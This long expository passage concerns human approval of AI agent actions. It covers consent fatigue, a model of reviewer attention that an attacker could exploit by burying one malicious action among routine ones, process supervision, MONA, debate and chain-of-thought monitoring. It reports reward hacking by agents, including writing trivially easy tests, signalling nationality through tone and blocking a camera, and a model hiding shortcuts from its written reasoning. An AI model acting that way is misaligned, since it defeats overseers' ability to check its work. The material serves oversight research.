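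The evidence for repetition consists of a few remarks from participants. Of the ten who knew about permissions but didn't look at them, three said they used to look. Another participant had worried about apps knowing her location, but gradually stopped worrying because so many apps asked for it. About 90% of apps displayed a permission warning, so a warning did little to distinguish a suspicious app from an ordinary one. This participant may have become habituated to the requests, or she may have reasonably concluded that they meant little.

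### More banners, same answers

The cookie study also tested repetition. During a week of ordinary browsing, the extension showed banners to some participants at most once every 10 minutes and to others at most once every 60 minutes. The first group saw about 75% more banners. If repetition wears people down, this group should have accepted more or closed more banners unread.

Acceptance was 0.3 percentage points higher in the frequent group and closing was 0.7 points lower, but neither difference was close to statistically significant. The standard errors imply a 95% interval of roughly −7 to +7 points for the difference in acceptance, so the study could have missed a modest effect. The 2025 version also reports no significant effect of frequency.

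Participants did disengage more over time. The share of banners they closed without choosing rose by about 1.6 percentage points per day in both groups. Farronato and colleagues think the most likely reason is that participants lost interest in the study. Days were not randomly assigned, so this trend is weaker evidence than the comparison between groups.

This counts against the view that repetition always breeds carelessness, but participants saw few banners. They averaged about 22 each during the week, roughly 16 in one group and 28 in the other, or between two and four a day. A programmer supervising a coding agent may answer that many prompts in half an hour. Both groups had also just answered nearly 20 banners in the opening session, so any habit that forms quickly may already have formed in both.

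### Warnings that people heeded

Security researchers long assumed that users ignore warnings. To test this, *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) measured how often users clicked through to the website anyway, across more than 25 million warnings that Firefox and Chrome displayed in May and June 2013.

In Firefox, people clicked through fewer than one in ten warnings about malware (harmful software) and phishing (sites that imitate others to steal passwords). In Chrome the figure was as high as 23%. Most of the people who turned back probably couldn't have explained how the browser had identified the danger. This general refusal is what we would expect if people who can't see the reasons for a warning rely on the base rate, because nearly all of these warnings were correct.

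SSL warnings appear when the browser can't confirm a website's identity. An attacker may be intercepting the connection, but often someone has just configured the site badly. People clicked through 33.0% of these warnings in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome. Because so many are false alarms, clicking through can be sensible, and a high click-through rate doesn't necessarily show carelessness.

Part of the gap between the browsers may come from how they handled repeated visits. By default, Firefox remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt imagine someone who turns back from one badly configured site and visits another nine times. In Firefox, this person sees two warnings and clicks through one, a rate of 50%. In Chrome, the same person is just as careful but sees ten warnings and clicks through nine, a rate of 90%. A user's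 approval rate can rise for the same reason when an agent keeps asking about something the user has already decided, which is one argument for standing rules.

Repetition may also have reduced attention, and the study found that people were less attentive to the more frequent warnings. But the browsers differed in too many other ways to isolate the cause. For example, Chrome didn't let users bypass the warning on some important sites, which could explain up to 15 points of the 37-point gap.

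Chrome's main SSL warning described the specific problem, and people clicked through 81.8% of warnings about an untrusted issuer but 57.4% of those about an expired certificate. Firefox left the problem out of its main warning and listed it in a second dialog, where people confirmed between 78% and 88% of the time whatever the problem was. This difference is consistent with people taking the reason for a warning into account when the main warning shows it. The comparison is imperfect, though, because everyone who reached Firefox's second dialog had already decided once to go ahead.

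When browsers put the details of a warning behind a link, people rarely opened them. They clicked "Help me understand" on 1.6% of Chrome's SSL warnings, and nobody in the Firefox data opened "Technical Details".

Users of the experimental "nightly" versions of Firefox clicked through 43.0% of SSL warnings, compared with 32.2% for users of the beta version. Akhawe and Felt assume, without testing it, that nightly users understand browsers better. If they are right, the users who understood browsers better clicked through warnings more often. Some of them may have been right that the site was harmless, and others may have been overconfident.

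### Attention as a limited supply

If every question uses up some attention, asking about more actions could let more harm through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turns this into a model of agent approvals. A program called a guard gives each action a risk score, lets low-scoring actions go ahead, and sends the rest to a human reviewer. The reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action after *ℓ* reviews is

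*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

where *C* is the reviewer's capacity. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 is perfect for the first 25 requests. Each further request then costs two percentage points. After 45 requests the catch rate is 60%, and from 65 onwards it stays at 20%.

Each harmless question therefore makes the reviewer more likely to approve dangerous requests that come later. If ten dangerous requests follow while the reviewer's attention is still declining, one extra question about a text file leads the reviewer to approve 0.2 more of them on average.

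Turan ran the model on a set of 125 coding-agent actions, deliberately weighted toward hard cases, and varied the share that the guard sent for review. Sending too few let dangerous actions through without human review, while sending too many exhausted the reviewer.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to send for review | Dangerous actions that get through at the best share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
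|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

On this account, safety rises with the number of questions and then falls. An attacker could exploit the fall by hiding one malicious action among many routine ones. With a capacity of 25 and a guard that sends 88% of routine actions for review, 50 routine actions are enough to give the malicious one a 40% chance of approval. If the guard sends only 26%, the attacker needs about 100 routine actions before the reviewer starts making mistakes.

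Nobody tested this on people. Turan chose the curve's shape, slope and floor, and says the inverted U follows from these choices. In the model, if the reviewer's capacity were 125 or more, reviewing everything would be best, because the reviewer would never make a mistake. The reviewer is also assumed never to take a break or reject a safe action because of tiredness. The disagreement about which actions were risky came from a language model playing three reviewers with different temperaments. Their agreement was moderate (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

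The model still helps reconcile results that seem to conflict. Two to four cookie banners a day would be within almost any reviewer's capacity, so finding no effect at that rate is weak evidence about someone who answers 80 prompts in an afternoon. The fall in catch rate over a coding session is more relevant, and researchers can measure it by planting errors.

The formula has no term for opacity, so in it a request to read a text file uses as much attention as a dense line of code. Harder prompts probably use more. If so, opacity and repetition would make each other worse, and an approver facing obscure commands would reach the decline sooner. This is a guess, but an experiment could test it by giving people the same number of requests in clear and obscure versions.

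### An obvious error with an AI's name on it

People can also let an error stand when the prompt is short, clear and new to them. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers one piece of student work with a grade of 5 out of 10. A list marked each of the student's five answers correct or incorrect. The fair grade was 8 in the harsh version, where four answers were correct, and 2 in the lenient version, where one was. Half the teachers read that a colleague had given the 5, and the other half read that an AI system had. All of them then entered the grade they thought the work deserved.

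When the grade was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up 1.39 points from the fair grade on average, compared with 1.59 points for those who thought it came from an AI. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 0.30 points, or 22% of the 1.39-point gap. When the grade was too lenient, the supposed source made no detectable difference.

Most of the teachers' error was there without the AI label, although the 22% has attracted more attention. The proposed grade was three points wrong, and the teachers had a list from which they could easily have worked out the right one. Even when the proposal carried a colleague's name, their final grades were well over a point from the fair grade. The AI label added about a third of a point to that error.

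It is less certain why the label mattered. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers defer to a strict AI because it seems competent. They base this on answers teachers gave after grading, which can't establish what caused the grade. The paper also reports that teachers rated human graders as more able than AI ones in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation.

The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology. The differences between these groups are uncertain, but like the browser data, they don't support the idea that people with more technical knowledge are less likely to go along. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports that the researchers are developing training that shows teachers how and when their judgment is likely to go wrong, because telling them that AI can make mistakes isn't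 enough.

The researchers kept the work equally clear for everyone, so their experiment is evidence about trust in the source. This matters for approval steps, where every agent's proposal is labeled as coming from an AI and people may answer carelessly even when the prompt is clear.

### How much of this is evidence about opacity

The table lists what each study varied and whether an answer could be wrong. If no answer could be wrong, the study has no catch rate, and high agreement may only mean that people were content to agree.

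| Study | What varied | Was it opacity? | Could an answer be wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch | Nothing relevant; everyone saw the same long terms | No | Arguably, given the clauses |
| Böhme and Köpsell | Wording, buttons and presentation | No | No, a matter of preference |
| Felt and colleagues | Nothing; a survey and observation | No | Not measured |
| Akhawe and Felt | Browser, type of warning and specific error, none at random | In part | Yes, but not known case by case |
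| Farronato and colleagues | Banner design and frequency | No | No, a matter of preference |
| Ma and colleagues | Explanations, highlighting, slides and pacing | In part, mixed with length and pacing | No, everyone saw one policy |
| Turan | Number of requests, in a simulation | No | Yes |
| Goulas and colleagues | Human or AI label, and direction of the error | No | Yes |

None of these studies changed opacity alone and then counted how many bad requests people accepted. The closest test is Hossain and colleagues' comparison of four approval interfaces, in which volunteers approved less than half as many harmful requests with the Ledger as with the conventional prompt. The Ledger also gave volunteers more to read, but that should have made them do worse, not better.

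It also shows that there are two ways a lack of understanding can lead people to approve requests. They may read a request and be unable to judge it, or they may stop reading. The volunteers with the conventional prompt typically took more than long enough to read its short description, so they had probably read it, but they still often couldn't tell a harmful request from a harmless one. There is fairly good evidence that opacity makes approval less informative in this way, as information theory would predict. The evidence that opacity makes people stop reading is much weaker. It consists mainly of correlations, such as the higher scores of Android users who looked at permissions, and no experiment here has shown that people who had stopped paying attention to a request start again when it is made clearer.

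The time approvers take to answer can help determine what to fix first. If they take their time and still miss harmful actions, the display is the first thing to examine. If they answer in a second, they may not read even a better display, so the number of questions and the position of the buttons are better places to start.

### Consent to data use and approval of an action

Cookie banners and AI approval prompts both interrupt a person who wants to get on with something else, and both go away when the person clicks yes. Any harm usually comes later, and the person may never see it. The lessons from cookie banners about hidden buttons and automatic clicking probably apply to approval prompts too.

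Consent to data use is mostly a matter of preference, though. Two people can understand the same policy equally well and give different answers without either being mistaken. Whether an agent is about to email the wrong customer is a question of fact, so an approval step can have a catch rate. Because a cookie banner can't have one, a 60% acceptance rate means something quite different there than it does for an approval step.

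The incentives also differ. A website that earns money from tracking benefits when a visitor consents, even if the visitor would have refused on reflection. An agent's developer may want fewer interruptions, but gains little when a customer approves the deletion of their own files. The approver has more at stake than the visitor and usually knows what the task was for, so they may give a prompt more attention than visitors give a banner. But they also see far more prompts, which may cancel out the extra attention.

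Browser warnings are the better comparison in one respect, because a site either is or isn't dangerous. But a browser warns only when it has detected a problem, whereas many agents ask for approval before every command of a certain type, suspicious or not. Malware warnings are nearly always justified, and people mostly obeyed them. Approval prompts for routine commands are nearly always false alarms, which makes them more like the SSL warnings that Chrome users clicked through seven times out of ten.

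## Approving steps instead of results

The savings figure in the aquarium task was hard to judge because it depended on several other figures, any of which could be wrong. A person could more easily have checked those figures one at a time, starting with the price of a youth ticket. AI developers apply the same idea in training through process supervision, in which people judge each step of a model's work instead of only the final result.

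Most of the evidence for judging steps comes from training, and only some of it applies to approval prompts. A training label influences what the model tends to do later. The labeler can spend a day on it, and a single wrong label does little damage. An approval prompt decides whether one particular action goes ahead now.

### How process supervision works

A model writes solutions to practice problems, one step per line, and people label each step correct or incorrect. A second model, called a process reward model, learns to predict these labels so it can score steps nobody has labeled. Developers use the scores to pick the best of many solutions, or to train the first model to write steps that score well.

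The alternative, outcome supervision, compares only the final answer with an answer key. This needs far less human work, since a key contains one number per problem instead of a judgment of each step. But it rewards a solution that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning.

A solution needs a single score if it is to compete with others. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) multiplies the estimated probabilities that the steps are correct:

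solution score = *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₖ

Multiplying ten step scores of 0.95 gives a solution score of about 0.60. Changing just one of those step scores to 0.1 would lower the solution score below 0.1. This makes sense for a calculation, because one wrong line can make every later line wrong.

### Two experiments in mathematics

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two kinds of supervision in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They measured two error rates on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. The final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. The trace error is the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contains at least one wrong step.

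In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the task is to find how many masks he uses in two days. A model trained on final answers correctly answered 12, but its reasoning included "there are 2 days in a day".

To collect step labels, the researchers showed people a problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and asked for the first step with a major mistake. A step counted as a major mistake if it stated something incorrect or if nobody could reach the right answer without undoing it. The researchers labeled all earlier steps correct, and that step and everything after it incorrect. They discarded about 20% of the data because annotators disagreed too often or problems were ambiguous, which left 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions. The annotators had a reference solution to check against, which an approver rarely has.

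In the comparisons below, the system wrote 96 solutions to each test problem and selected one.

| What the model learned from | How the system selected a solution | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written steps | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Scorer trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
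| Human-written steps | Scorer trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written steps | Scorer trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Models that learned from final answers got nearly as many answers right as models that learned from human-written steps, but more of their right answers rested on wrong reasoning. The trace error rates are rough estimates from 200 problems per model. The 3.5% in the last row would be 0.5% if a mistake counted only when both raters saw it, and 6.5% if one rater was enough. The gap between the last two rows is therefore too small to conclude much from.

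A scorer trained only on final answers did about as well as one trained on step labels. It agreed with the human step labels more often (85%) than with the final-answer labels it had learned from (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold in other fields, where a wrong step is more likely to lead to a result that people rate highly.

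Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found a clearer advantage for step labels in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), which used harder problems from mathematics competitions. People labeled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The researchers then had a model write up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems and compared three ways of choosing one. A scorer trained on step labels chose a correct answer for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for a scorer trained on final answers and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. The two scorers were trained on different solutions, so this comparison isn't quite fair, but step labels still did better in smaller experiments that trained both kinds of scorer on the same solutions.

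### What later work changed

Labeling 800,000 steps by hand is expensive, and many later projects automate it. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes the usual substitute. Software takes a partial solution, has a model finish it many times, and counts how often the answer is right. If 12 of 16 continuations succeed, the last step of the partial solution gets a score of 0.75. This produces many labels, but no person has judged the steps. The score is a forecast based on results, so the method works only when software can check the final answer.

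According to *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025), existing step scorers typically do poorly on problems harder than those in the two standard collections, and worse than a general language model asked to criticize each step. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly on step scores can learn to exploit the scorer's systematic errors without reasoning any better. Judging steps therefore doesn't remove the problem that Wen and colleagues found when they trained models to win approval, because a model can also learn to win approval for individual steps.

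Researchers have also applied step checking outside mathematics. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a scorer for systems that look things up while they reason, where each step must be checked for both its logic and its support in the retrieved text. For agents, *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that the correctness of a single action isn't clear-cut, so developers estimate it from eventual outcomes. Its method replaces the learned scorer with software that checks each result against the type its operation declares. Such a check is hard to fool, but it covers only the declared type. It could confirm that a step returned a date, but not that the date was right.

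### Approval-directed agents

In 2014, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed building whole agents around human judgment of their actions. Most discussion of AI safety had assumed machines that pursue goals. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes the worry that such machines could shape the future according to their goals as much as ours. According to Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, an approval-directed agent picks the action that its human operator would rate best on reflection, rather than pursuing a goal of this kind.

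Suppose an agent manages a company's accounts. If its goal is to keep the total of unpaid invoices low, it could do so by deleting them. An approval-directed agent would predict that the company's accountant would rate the deletion terribly, so it would do something else, even if nobody had anticipated this trick and forbidden it.

The agent usually predicts the rating a person would give after careful thought, instead of asking for it. Approval in Christiano's sense is therefore quite different from a click on a prompt. An accountant who approves a payment in two seconds might have answered differently after an hour's thought. An agent trained on such clicks would learn to predict them instead of the accountant's considered judgment.

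Christiano thought that such an agent would usually be about as useful as one that pursues a goal, but simpler to specify and less easily derailed by mistakes. One reason is that the operator has to evaluate only the action, not every consequence it might have. But the operator still needs some idea of what the action will lead to, or they will give a high rating to a harmless-looking first step in a bad plan.

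### MONA

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method from Google DeepMind that makes a similar idea testable. It addresses reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score in a way its designers wouldn't want. It focuses mainly on hacks that take several steps, where an early action prepares for a later one and neither looks wrong by itself.

Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans because a reward at the end also strengthens the earlier actions that led to it. When it trains action *i*, it counts all the rewards from that point on:

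ordinary training: *rᵢ* + *rᵢ*₊₁ + … + *rₙ*

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It counts only the immediate reward, *rᵢ*, and an approval score, *Aᵢ*:

MONA: *rᵢ* + *Aᵢ*

The approval score is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. Training does not credit the action with any later reward. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer expects to work.

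The clearest of the three test environments involves programming, and it has two steps.

1. The agent reads a description of a small programming problem and writes ten tests, each with an input and the expected output. A language model scores the tests for validity and correctness but ignores whether they cover the problem well.
2. The agent writes a program. Its score depends on how many of its own tests the program passes.

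The agent can cheat by writing tests that are correct but far too easy. If the problem is to decide whether a number is prime, it could test only numbers that aren't prime, such as 4, 6 and 8. A program that always answers "no" would then pass every test.

Some invented scores show why the two methods treat this differently.

| Tests the agent writes | Score for the tests | Score for the program | Total |
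|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Correct but too easy | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Ordinary training compares the totals, so it favors the easy tests. When MONA trains the test-writing step, it compares only the scores for the tests, which are equal, so the agent gains nothing by making them easy. If the scorer gave the easy tests a slightly lower score of 0.9, MONA would favor the thorough ones, while ordinary training would still favor the easy ones, by 1.9 to 1.7. A weak preference in the overseer can therefore be enough to steer the agent toward thorough tests under MONA when it isn't enough under ordinary training.

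The agent in the experiment was a Gemini 1.5 Flash model that the researchers had told to program badly, so that training had something to improve. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that all had the same correct output, and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured score was high, but its programs did badly on good tests it had never seen. With MONA, the measured score was lower but the programs were better. Both versions received the same feedback on each step, and both tried this cheat during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

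MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the second step, the agent could write a program that recognizes each test input and returns the expected output. The agent still has an incentive to make the current action look good to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues argue that one-step cheating is often easier to detect and prevent than cheating spread over several steps.

### What MONA costs

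An agent trained with MONA will almost by definition earn less measured reward than one trained in the ordinary way. This is a real loss only to the extent that the missed reward would have come from good work.

In another environment, the agent reviewed loan applications. It first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers had constructed the data so that the "correct" decision always matched the applicant's nationality, but matched the sign of their cash flow only 70% of the time. With MONA, the agent scored about as well as it could without using nationality. This lowered its measured accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, but all of the lost accuracy had come from information the agent wasn't supposed to use.

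The loss occurs when the agent could have found a good strategy that people don't understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer forecasting its value would have scored it badly, so a program trained with MONA would have struggled to learn it. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of the time and advised developers to improve their monitoring first. They saw MONA as preparation for agents whose plans people can't follow.

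How well this method works also depends on the overseer's forecasts. In a simple grid game, the researchers deliberately added errors to these forecasts. The worse the forecasts became, the more steps of real reward the agent had to see in training to play well. But seeing more steps also made it more likely to find the game's built-in cheat, which was to block a camera so that it could score twice. Even with large errors, the agent played well without cheating under some settings.

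### Approval that depends on results

In MONA, the problem returns if overseers are shown what actually happened, even though this is an obvious way to improve their forecasts. In the loan task, the researchers replaced the overseer's judgment with a result. A fixed copy of the model read each rewritten application and made a decision, and the quality of that decision became the approval score. The agent soon learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, and the fixed copy detected it.

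This limits how developers can use the feedback recommended earlier for slow consequences. Overseers can study how past actions turned out and learn to forecast better, but a developer who uses MONA shouldn't raise an action's score because that action turned out well. Better forecasting can also lead an overseer to approve cheating. Farquhar and colleagues describe a prediction market in which traders notice the hidden nationality signal and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the cheat without knowing it was there.

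The constraint doesn't apply to an approval prompt that nobody uses for training, so showing the approver the result of a realistic trial run can only help. But such a prompt gives none of MONA's protection. If ordinary training has already taught an agent a plan with several innocent-looking steps, asking a person about each step won't change the plan, and the person may approve every step.

### Judging a step on its own

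Approving a step is informative only if the approver can judge it from what came before, without knowing what comes after. This is easy in grade-school mathematics, where anyone can see whether three times two is six. It is harder to judge whether an agent should open a particular folder, because the answer may depend on what the agent does with the contents.

Labelers can mark a step as bad if it is too hard to verify. *VersaPRM* (2025) requires a good step to be easy to verify through common knowledge, a simple calculation or a quick reference. A step that takes extensive effort to verify counts as bad even if it is correct. In training, this rule pushes the model towards work that people can follow. At an approval prompt, the equivalent is the earlier rule of rejecting whatever the approver can't check.

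Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to use the largest step that they can evaluate accurately. Smaller steps only require more labels during training, but they interrupt a person who has to approve each one. The median coding session that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied had 59 actions, and a person who had to approve all of them would probably stop reading.

### Whether good steps make a good whole

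Judging steps is especially useful in mathematics because if the starting facts are true and every line follows from the lines before it, the last line is also true. Correct steps may still never reach an answer, but then the last line shows that the problem is unsolved. Someone who has checked every line therefore doesn't need to check the whole separately.

Small error rates compound over many steps. If each step has the same independent chance *e* of being wrong, the chance that all *n* steps are correct is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, a 59-step solution would be free of errors only 55% of the time.

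Agent workflows often lack the property itself, so they can go wrong even if no step does. In the earlier invoice example, permitted steps completed a forbidden workflow. The same can happen with quantities. Suppose an agent may make payments of up to $1,000 without special permission, and the month's budget is $5,000. An approver who sees ten payments of $900 one at a time could reasonably approve them all, because each is within the limit, but together they exceed the budget by $4,000.

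A workflow can also fail because a step is missing. *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (2024) gives the example of an AI-written note about a patient with neck strain that left out a planned MRI scan. Scoring the existing steps can't reveal this omission, so the system gives each medical problem a separate score for completeness. *BioPRM* (2026), which checks laboratory protocols, likewise judges each step and then the whole protocol separately. Someone who approves an agent's actions one by one needs a similar check of the whole workflow, because approving each action doesn't establish that the workflow is acceptable.

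### Whether the displayed step did the work

A written proof is valid or invalid regardless of how the model found it. Similarly, the harness carries out the tool call the model wrote, regardless of the reasoning behind it. But an approver who relies on the agent's stated reasons for a call also depends on those reasons being accurate. Uesato and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning doesn't necessarily represent its internal reasoning, most of which happens inside the neural network.

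One loan agent with ordinary training wrote in its summary that a Welsh applicant had a very low debt-to-income ratio. Her yearly income was only $355 more than her expenses. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the agent's summary stressed how little disposable income she had. Neither summary mentioned nationality, and a person approving either one would have found accurate figures and a plausible argument. The researchers had to change the nationality and compare the decisions to discover that it affected them.

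Written reasoning can still be useful evidence. *CoT Monitoring*, a paper from OpenAI, reports that a language model that could read an agent's reasoning caught reward hacking much better than one that saw only its actions and outputs. Developers may be tempted to go further and train the agent on those judgments, penalizing any step that reveals a shortcut.

Google did this by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent over the run, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them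 rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those with some mention would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A developer who watched only the model's language would have seen a large improvement while its behavior got worse.

The change also makes reading the reasoning less informative. Suppose a monitor rejected every shortcut the model mentioned and nothing else. The likelihood ratio of its approval would equal the share of shortcuts that went unmentioned, which rose from 0.11 to 0.36 over the run. Approval would therefore have lowered the odds that the model had taken a shortcut by 89% at the start of the run and by 64% at the end.

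This was a small run that didn't contribute to a released model. Google has some evidence that the penalty was responsible, because in a comparable run where the reasoning wasn't visible, the model mentioned shortcuts about equally often throughout. But hidden reasoning can have other causes. In one of the loan experiments, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality instead of penalizing it, and the agent still hid it. They think the original model was already reluctant to mention nationality.

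Google cites its result as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Developers can follow this policy and still let an approver read the reasoning before an action, as long as nobody trains the model on the approver's reaction to it. If developers do train the model on approvals, basing them on the action alone reduces the pressure on the model to hide a shortcut.

Even without such pressure, a model's reasoning may not stay readable. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called the ability to monitor this reasoning fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it. In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Constantin (2026) reported in September that safety researchers believed OpenAI's Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text than earlier models. When a model writes down less of its reasoning,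 an approver has to rely more on the action itself.

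## Hearing an argument against the action

The agent that chose an action also gives the reasons for it, so those reasons are unlikely to include the strongest argument against it. A second AI system could supply that argument. The approver would then only have to check the objection, which is easier than finding the flaw unaided. Debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, is the most studied way of producing such objections.

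### The rules of debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge unaided. Two equally capable systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A person then decides which system gave the most true and useful information. One system's win is the other's loss, so each gains by exposing the other's errors. Neither has to defend a falsehood, and both may give the same answer.

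The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, training should teach both systems that honest arguments win. Irving and colleagues think experiments should test the claim.

The debates were meant for training, and a trained system would answer without an opponent. An approval step would instead show the argument to the person about to decide.

### Why one disputed point can be enough

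Suppose an agent asks to delete a folder of 4,096 old files because each has an identical copy in the backup. The approver can't compare 4,096 pairs of files. A second system objects that `ledger_2019.xlsx` has no identical copy. The agent replies that the backup does contain a file with that name. The second system answers that the backup's version lacks the last three months of the year. The approver opens both files, sees the gap and rejects the deletion.

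The agent's claim covered thousands of files, but the approver looked at two. A complete case for or against the deletion would be a tree, with a branch for every file and further branches for every reply. A debate follows a single branch, and the opponent has a strong incentive to choose the one most likely to win. If that objection fails, this is some evidence that the others would fail too. The strength of that evidence depends on the opponent's ability, since a weak opponent might have missed the ledger.

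Debate can also reduce the work of checking a long sum. Suppose the agent says that 1,024 invoices total $412,300, and the opponent disagrees. The agent must then give separate totals for the first 512 invoices and the last 512. If these add up to $412,300 but the overall total is wrong, at least one of them is wrong, and the opponent says which. The agent splits that half in the same way. After ten splits, the two systems disagree about a single invoice, and the approver opens it. The approver adds two numbers ten times instead of adding up all 1,024 invoices.

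Irving and colleagues compare a similar procedure with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. A judge with limited time can answer only fairly easy questions alone. If an AI system proposes solutions, the judge can also settle questions in NP, where solutions are easy to check. Each round of objection and reply extends the range, and with enough rounds it reaches PSPACE, roughly the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. For example, a novice can't tell which opening move in a game of Go is best, but can watch two perfect players finish the game and count the score.

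This result assumes perfect play and a judge who never gets the small final check wrong. The original theory also assumed the honest side could perform impossibly long calculations. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed that assumption with rules under which the honest side needs only a manageable number of steps, even if a dishonest opponent uses vastly more. These results don't establish whether people judge debates well.

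### When the judge can't see the evidence

The first experiments hid information from the judge. Irving and colleagues showed an AI judge six pixels from a picture of a handwritten digit. With randomly chosen pixels, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits. In the debates, an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels. The liar could choose misleading pixels but couldn't fake them, and the honest debater won 88.9% of the time.

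Khan, Hughes and colleagues ran a similar experiment with science-fiction stories (*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, 2024). The debaters could read the story, but the judges saw only the arguments and quotations, with software marking which quotations were genuine. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer without an opponent. The consultant defended the wrong answer half the time.

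| Help for the judge | Human judges correct | AI judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

When the researchers selected the most persuasive arguments, AI judges became more accurate with debate and less accurate with consultancy.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks with AI judges. Debate beat consultancy on all nine, but it clearly beat a judge answering alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. In mathematics, coding and logic, where everyone had the same information, the results were mixed.

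Much of the early benefit therefore came from better observability. A debater who quotes a hidden document adds to the facts the approver can see. Showing the whole document may work better. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, an AI judge that read the story was right 92.5% of the time, compared with 75.6% for debate. Debate is more useful when the evidence is a log of several thousand lines and the approver needs to find the three that matter.

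The approver also needs to know that the quotations are real. Khan and colleagues expect that, without the software that checked the quotations, a debater could have made up a different story to fit the wrong answer. In the earlier `report.csv` case, an opponent could say the file contained raw invoice rows, but the approver would need to see those rows to know whether to believe the opponent.

### Claims outside the judges' expertise

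Approvers often start with a mistaken belief, and a useful objection has to change their minds. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, with 507 human judgments over five experiments. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each, with one true and one false statement per pair. In one pair, the true statement was that American policy on supersonic aviation in the 1970s had restricted an existing market, and the false one was that it had supported exploratory research.

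The researchers recruited people so that about half began with the correct general belief about their topic. Each participant chose a statement, rated their confidence, took part in a debate or consultancy session, and chose again. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended an assigned statement in three turns of at most 100 words. In consultancy, one copy defended its assigned statement and the participant could question it. In two experiments, participants also discussed the debate with other people or with two AI systems before giving a final answer.

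| Experiment | Correct before | Correct after the debate or consultancy | Correct after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
| Debate, then a question on a related claim | 50.6% | 58.4% | |
| Consultancy | 51.25% | 48.75% | |
| Debate, then discussion with people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with AI systems | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

Of the changes in the table, only the rise in the first row was statistically significant (*p* = 0.028 after correction for multiple comparisons). The percentages imply that 38 of 92 judges were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. With consultancy, the number who were right fell from 41 to 39 of 80, although participants became more confident.

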